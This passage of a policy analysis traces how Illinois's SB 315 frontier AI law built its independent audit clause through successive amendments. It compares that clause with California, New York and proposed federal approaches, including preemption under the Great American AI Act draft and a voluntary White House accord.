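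In May, Edly-Allen moved the proposal to SB 315, which started in January 2025 as a change to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Her first amendment, filed on 11 May, replaced the text about loans with a frontier AI law.

Much of this text, including the requirement to describe the use of third parties, followed California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. But Edly-Allen added an audit clause very close to the one New York had dropped. It would require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" and the third party to work "consistent with best practices". The wording is closer to New York's than to SB 1047's, which referred to a "third-party auditor" and "best practices for auditors". The table shows the main parts of the clause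 in four versions.

| Part of the clause | SB 1047, enrolled (2024) | RAISE Act, as introduced (2025) | SB 315, first amendment | SB 315, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of internal controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lead auditor's signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90 days for a newly covered developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conduct standard | "best practices for auditors" | "best practices" | "best practices" | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
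| Competence test | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on financial interests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on pay tied to results | No | No | No | Yes |
| State agency must issue audit rules | Yes | No | No | No |

The requirement to assess internal controls goes back to SB 1047. In Illinois, the assessment must cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance, so an auditor has to check whether the company has appointed a responsible executive and whether that executive has real authority. If a developer's sales director could overrule the head of safety's objection to a release without giving a reason, the auditor should report that as a weakness even if no dangerous release had yet occurred.

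The requirement for the lead auditor's signature also comes from SB 1047. It makes one person responsible for certifying the results. The 90-day rule comes from New York and gives a company that has just become a large developer time to find an auditor, which SB 1047 did not expressly do.

Like New York, Illinois left out SB 1047's system of state audit rules. The first amendment to the Illinois bill therefore had the same weakness as the RAISE Act as introduced. Neither text defined a qualified auditor or required an agency to define one.

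### What the second amendment added and removed

Edly-Allen's second amendment, filed on 19 May, largely fixed that weakness. It added the rules on auditing standards, competence, financial interests and payment. It also required the audit report to list the personnel involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. The clause had contained no express test of the auditor eight days earlier, and its new test was the most detailed in any American audit mandate for frontier developers.

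The same amendment also weakened the audit by moving its start date from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028 and loosening what the auditor must report. Under the first amendment, the report had to include "any identified instances of noncompliance". In the version that became law, the report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe only "material deviations" and the reasons for them.

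For example, a developer's framework might require twelve safety tests before each release, and the auditor might discover that staff skipped one. The bill's first amendment would have required the auditor to report the omission. Now the auditor must decide whether it was material. An auditor might reasonably leave out a skipped test that duplicated another, but it would be hard to justify leaving out a skipped test for biological weapons risk. The change makes reports shorter but also makes the competence requirement more important, because an auditor with no technical knowledge could mistake a serious omission for a trivial one.

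The state also lost access to information. The first amendment would have let the Attorney General and the emergency management agency see the audit report on request, with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The second lets the developer redact the report for other reasons too, including trade secrets and cybersecurity. Oddly, it also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report that those offices hold, perhaps because the drafters expected investigators to obtain some in lawsuits.

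The new audit date is also the deadline for large developers to have a framework. An auditor hired in January 2028 may therefore have little to examine under the framework requirement, although many developers will already have a framework because of SB 53. The auditor could also examine a year of earlier conduct under other parts of the law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins, and the duty to publish a report on each new model has no later start date.

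Together, the changes look like a compromise, with stricter tests for auditors in return for a later start and less disclosure. But Edly-Allen may simply have been correcting an early draft, since some changes helped both sides. For instance, the second amendment let developers impose security rules on auditors but also promised auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work.

The last two amendments did not change the audit clause. The third amendment, filed on 20 May, deleted a sentence that barred cities with home-rule powers from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial communications with consumers. Illinois still reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago could not write its own test for auditors.

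The fourth amendment to the Illinois bill, filed on 21 May, could affect who has to hire an auditor. It removes two sentences about companies that modify a frontier model made by someone else. One excluded the original developer from the definition of a frontier developer in that situation, and the other included the modifying company only if it met the definition itself. Without those sentences, it is less clear whether a large company that lightly modifies another developer's model would need its own audit. The general definition counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes towards the threshold, but such a company could argue that the original training should not count against it because another developer did it.

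### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate Executive Committee recommended the second amendment by 13 votes to 0 on 20 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The full Senate passed the bill the next day by 52 to 5, and the House then passed it by 110 to 0. The bill was ready for the governor by 29 May, less than three weeks after the first amendment.

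The speed partly reflects support from the industry. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators had modelled SB 315 on the laws in New York and California at the urging of industry lobbyists. A company that must already follow those two laws gains from a third that uses the same definitions. However, the lobbyists' request does not explain the audit requirement, which neither of the other laws had and which was SB 315's main departure from the template the lobbyists wanted.

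The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reported broad support for the bill among industry leaders, but also concern. Representative Daniel Didech carried the bill in the House, where no member voted against it. Capitol News Illinois reported that some advocates regarded it as only a first step. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen called it a bipartisan law that would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

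Law firms give two different dates for the signing. Levi and colleagues give 6 July, which is probably right. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on a Monday, and 6 July 2026 was a Monday.

### The federal discussion draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, before Pritzker signed the Illinois law. The draft proposed a federal system that could displace that law. Roll Call (2026) reported that the 269-page draft had four other backers from both parties and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

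The federal draft would require an assessor to obtain a licence before its first engagement as an independent verification organization (IVO). In Illinois, an accounting firm that contracts with AI safety specialists can probably audit a developer without official permission.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists these organisations among the draft's main provisions on frontier models, along with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois regulates the same subjects, so the draft's preemption provision, which blocks state laws, would likely block its audit clause. If the three-year ban started on 1 January 2027, it would run until the end of 2029. Illinois could not require the audits due in 2028 and 2029, and its clause would first apply in 2030, unless Congress extended the ban.

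The draft has no legal force, though, and may not pass. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the draft's sponsors had not formally introduced it in Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, described it as a text meant to prompt discussion and feedback. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House Democratic commission on AI criticised it as inadequate to the scale of the problem. Roll Call reported that Trahan had faced significant opposition over preemption.

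### Replacing the Illinois audit with a federal one

A federal audit could also replace the state's under Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315, which requires the emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that developers may follow instead of the state law. The bill's first amendment would have let a federal text replace only the section on reporting safety incidents, so developers would still have needed an Illinois audit.

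The Illinois General Assembly's second amendment let a federal text replace the whole Act, including the audit, only if the federal text required independent third-party audits, with requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. If Congress enacted the IVO system without preempting the state law, the agency would have to compare the two. A federal licence that tested an auditor's expertise and finances might well qualify. If the federal rules allowed an IVO to own shares in the developer it audited, the agency would have good reason to refuse, because Illinois bans such holdings. But Illinois did not define "substantially equivalent", so the agency would have some discretion.

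If the agency accepted the federal system, developers could choose it by filing a declaration. The federal test would then determine who could audit them. A developer that did not meet the federal requirements would violate the Illinois Act, so the state's Attorney General could still seek penalties.

President Donald Trump's executive order of mid-2026 would probably not qualify as a substitute. According to Roll Call, it sets up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Developers can decline these reviews, and a federal agency is not the independent third party that Section 17 requires.

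### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor is the kind of outside check that New York and California had dropped, but under the accord it is only a voluntary commitment.

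A voluntary agreement between the president and companies cannot override a state statute. The accord also seems unable to replace the Illinois audit under Section 17, because a federal text must require audits to do so, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord. A federal agency could try to turn the commitments into guidance, but the guidance would need rules on incident reporting and auditors comparable to those in Illinois.

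From 2028, any signatory to the EU Code that is also a large frontier developer will still need an auditor that meets the Illinois tests. It could use the same firm for both purposes if the firm is competent and neither the firm nor the developer has a financial interest in the other.
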